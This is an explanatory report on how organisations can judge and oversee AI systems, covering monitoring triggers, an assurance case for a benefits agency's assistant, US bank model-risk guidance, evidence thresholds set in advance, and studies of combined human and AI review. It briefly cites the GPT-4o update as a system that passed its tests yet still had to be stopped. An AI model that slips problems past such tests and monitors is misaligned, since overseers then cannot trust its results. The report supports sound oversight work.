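Organisations need to agree on how to respond when a trigger is reached. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would start a review or a correction, but complained that organisations had no clear plan for handling the anomalies they found. Morgan (2026) proposes that crossing a threshold should lead to human intervention or a return to an earlier version, but the proposal is conceptual and has not been tested on a working system.

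The arrangement can also keep experts from seeing problems that the trigger does not measure. The agency should therefore keep its random sample and also let advisers open a case without showing that any threshold has been crossed.

### An assurance case for the assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used such cases, which they usually call safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a claim that is either true or false, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

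The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, the claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the benefits agency, the claim might be: "Release 5.0 of the assistant, with version 32 of its instructions, is acceptable for answering general questions about benefits on the agency's website for the next six months." The table breaks this claim into steps. All the results in it are invented.

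| Step | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The definition of a serious error covers mistakes that could cost a claimant income or a home | Advisers' review of past complaints | Judgement |
| 2. One such error in 10,000 answers is acceptable | A decision by the agency's board, with reasons | Judgement |
| 3. The test questions resemble those claimants will ask | Random draw from the last three months' enquiries; no major change in the rules is due | Data about the past, judgement about the future |
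| 4. The assistant makes no more than 1 serious error in 10,000 answers | One error in 47,400 answers, in a test that allowed one | Data |
| 5. The staff who marked the test can recognise serious errors | They found 95 of 100 errors hidden among other answers | Data, plus a judgement that the hidden errors resemble real ones |
| 6. The agency will notice if the rate doubles | A control chart with a chance of more than 90 per cent of an alarm in the first month | Data, if the grader keeps catching the same share of errors |
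| 7. No unknown kind of failure is likely to do serious harm | Two specialists searched for two weeks and found none | Mostly judgement |

Steps 4 and 5 each look satisfactory, but they don't fit together, which nobody might have noticed if they had been in separate reports. The test supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 only if the staff catch every serious error. If they catch 95 per cent, the bound rises to about 1 in 9,500, or almost 32 errors a month, and the assistant misses its target. The agency would need to check about 49,900 answers and find no more than one error, and to check still more to allow for uncertainty in the 95 per cent figure, which is based on 100 hidden errors.

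Writing out the steps also shows which ones share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether one cause could undermine several parts of it. If the same three people defined serious errors, marked the test and hid the 100 errors, a rule they all misunderstood would undermine steps 1, 4 and 5. The case should also state which changes would reopen it, such as a new model for step 4 or a new housing law for step 3.

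Lee and colleagues separate statistical arguments in an assurance case, such as showing that a failure rate is below a limit, from normative ones, which infer safety from a system's compliance with an accepted framework. A normative argument adds little evidence of its own and is only as good as the framework. Readers can easily mistake compliance for a finding about how the system behaves.

The greatest danger is that the people who write the case already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who worked on it had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. To guard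 against this, the benefits agency could have one adviser write the opposite case from the same evidence, arguing that release 5.0 is unacceptable.

### Model validation in banks

Banks have combined measurement and judgement for years when they check the statistical models that, for example, estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their guidance of 2011 on this work. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides validation into three parts:

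- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, data and the qualitative judgements behind it.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's outputs with what happened, for example how many borrowers repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The first part is mostly expert judgement, and the other two are mostly measurement. Neither automatically outranks the other. If a model depends heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis helps show how good that judgement was. Experts decide what range of performance is acceptable, and whether a poor result calls for an adjustment or a new model.

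The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The three welfare advisers have the expertise and probably the independence, but they lack the standing unless the official has to answer their objection.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider both new and fast-changing, so it would not cover a bank's equivalent of the benefits assistant. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, according to *Model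 Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The same office announced a framework for its examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative systems and agents that the April guidance leaves out. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure rather than with the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can start payments may need closer checks than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster explains that monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could do material harm.

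This framework does not bind banks either, and examiners are meant to apply judgement according to each bank's size, complexity and risks. It lists things for them to look at but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

### Fixing the standard of evidence in advance

If people decide how much evidence they need after they have seen the results, they can adjust the standard to fit the answer they want. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a rule against this. An organisation should take a decision D only if its confidence, given the evidence E, exceeds a threshold set beforehand:

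Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

The confidence threshold τ is higher for decisions with more at stake. If confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision. Srivastava and Sah compare this confidence to the legal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which concerns whether the evidence is good enough. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced it in a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and monitors it for drift. The other has just the accuracy figure, so only the first hospital can justify continued use with high confidence.

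Srivastava and Sah set no numerical threshold, but an agency that treats confidence as a probability can derive one. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, release is the better choice when confidence that the model is safe exceeds L/(L + 1). The threshold is 90 per cent when L is 9 and 99 per cent when L is 99. To use this rule, the people in charge have to state L before they know which answer will suit them.

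Bellibatlu and colleagues offer a more practical version. Their method gives a system a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive on most of its tests, by comparing 95 per cent intervals with thresholds that users can change before they start. The agency could write a similar rule for its 30,000-question test, with one-sided 95 per cent bounds:

| Serious errors found | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
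| 0 | Pass | The upper bound is within the tolerance |
| 1 to 6 | Inconclusive | The true rate could be on either side of the tolerance |
| 7 or more | Fail | Even the lower bound is above the tolerance |

An assistant whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would get an inconclusive verdict about 92 per cent of the time, so the agency has to decide in advance how it will respond to one. It could keep the old model until the provider supplies better evidence, or launch the new one and use it unless somebody shows that it is harmful. To choose, the agency has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which it cannot settle from the test results.

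AI developers have been reluctant to commit themselves in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25 per cent for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework listed possible ways to assess the safeguards, but left an internal advisory group to decide at the time whether they were sufficient. The paper criticised this as too open to discretion.

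Discretion has some value, however, as the GPT-4o update showed. A strict rule based on the tests OpenAI had then would also have approved it. A better rule might let experts stop a system that has passed its tests but not release one that has failed. OpenAI later moved in this direction by committing to block releases over qualitative warnings even when the metrics were good. Such a rule would cause some needless delays, since clinicians who were free to overrule a formula usually made its predictions worse. The agency should therefore record every veto with its reasons and check later how many were justified.

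### Whether combined review works better

There is little direct evidence on whether overseers who combine measurement and judgement reach better decisions than those who rely on only one. The closest studies cover single cases, where people and programs work on the same task.

The most encouraging result comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women. In one group, a program gave each X-ray a risk score, and one radiologist read most of the images while two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without the program. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same share of false alarms. The risk score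 served as a measured trigger much like the agency's, and radiologists with the program clearly did better than those without it. But they could also see the program's marks on the images, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the trigger. The trial also had no group in which the program worked alone.

Combining human and AI judgement does not always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger, presumably because people could not tell when to defer to it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and newer systems are stronger at many tasks, which may make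 harmful human interventions more common.

Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials who had traditionally scored each bid for a public contract. On 200 artificial bids, two officials were inconsistent in 3.0 per cent of cases, and an official and the model in 2.8 per cent. The difference amounts to less than one bid, so it is no evidence of an improvement. They set a limit of 5 per cent for the added risk, but compared it with the 2.8 per cent rate instead of the change in the rate. Applied to the change, a limit of five percentage points would have allowed inconsistency to rise from 3 to 8 per cent.

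The benefits agency could run its own comparison by hiding 100 known serious errors among several thousand answers and having the answers checked in three ways: by the grader alone, by advisers with a fixed number of hours, and by advisers who spend the same hours on answers the grader has flagged. Some of the errors should come from a recent rule change, because the grader is most likely to miss those.
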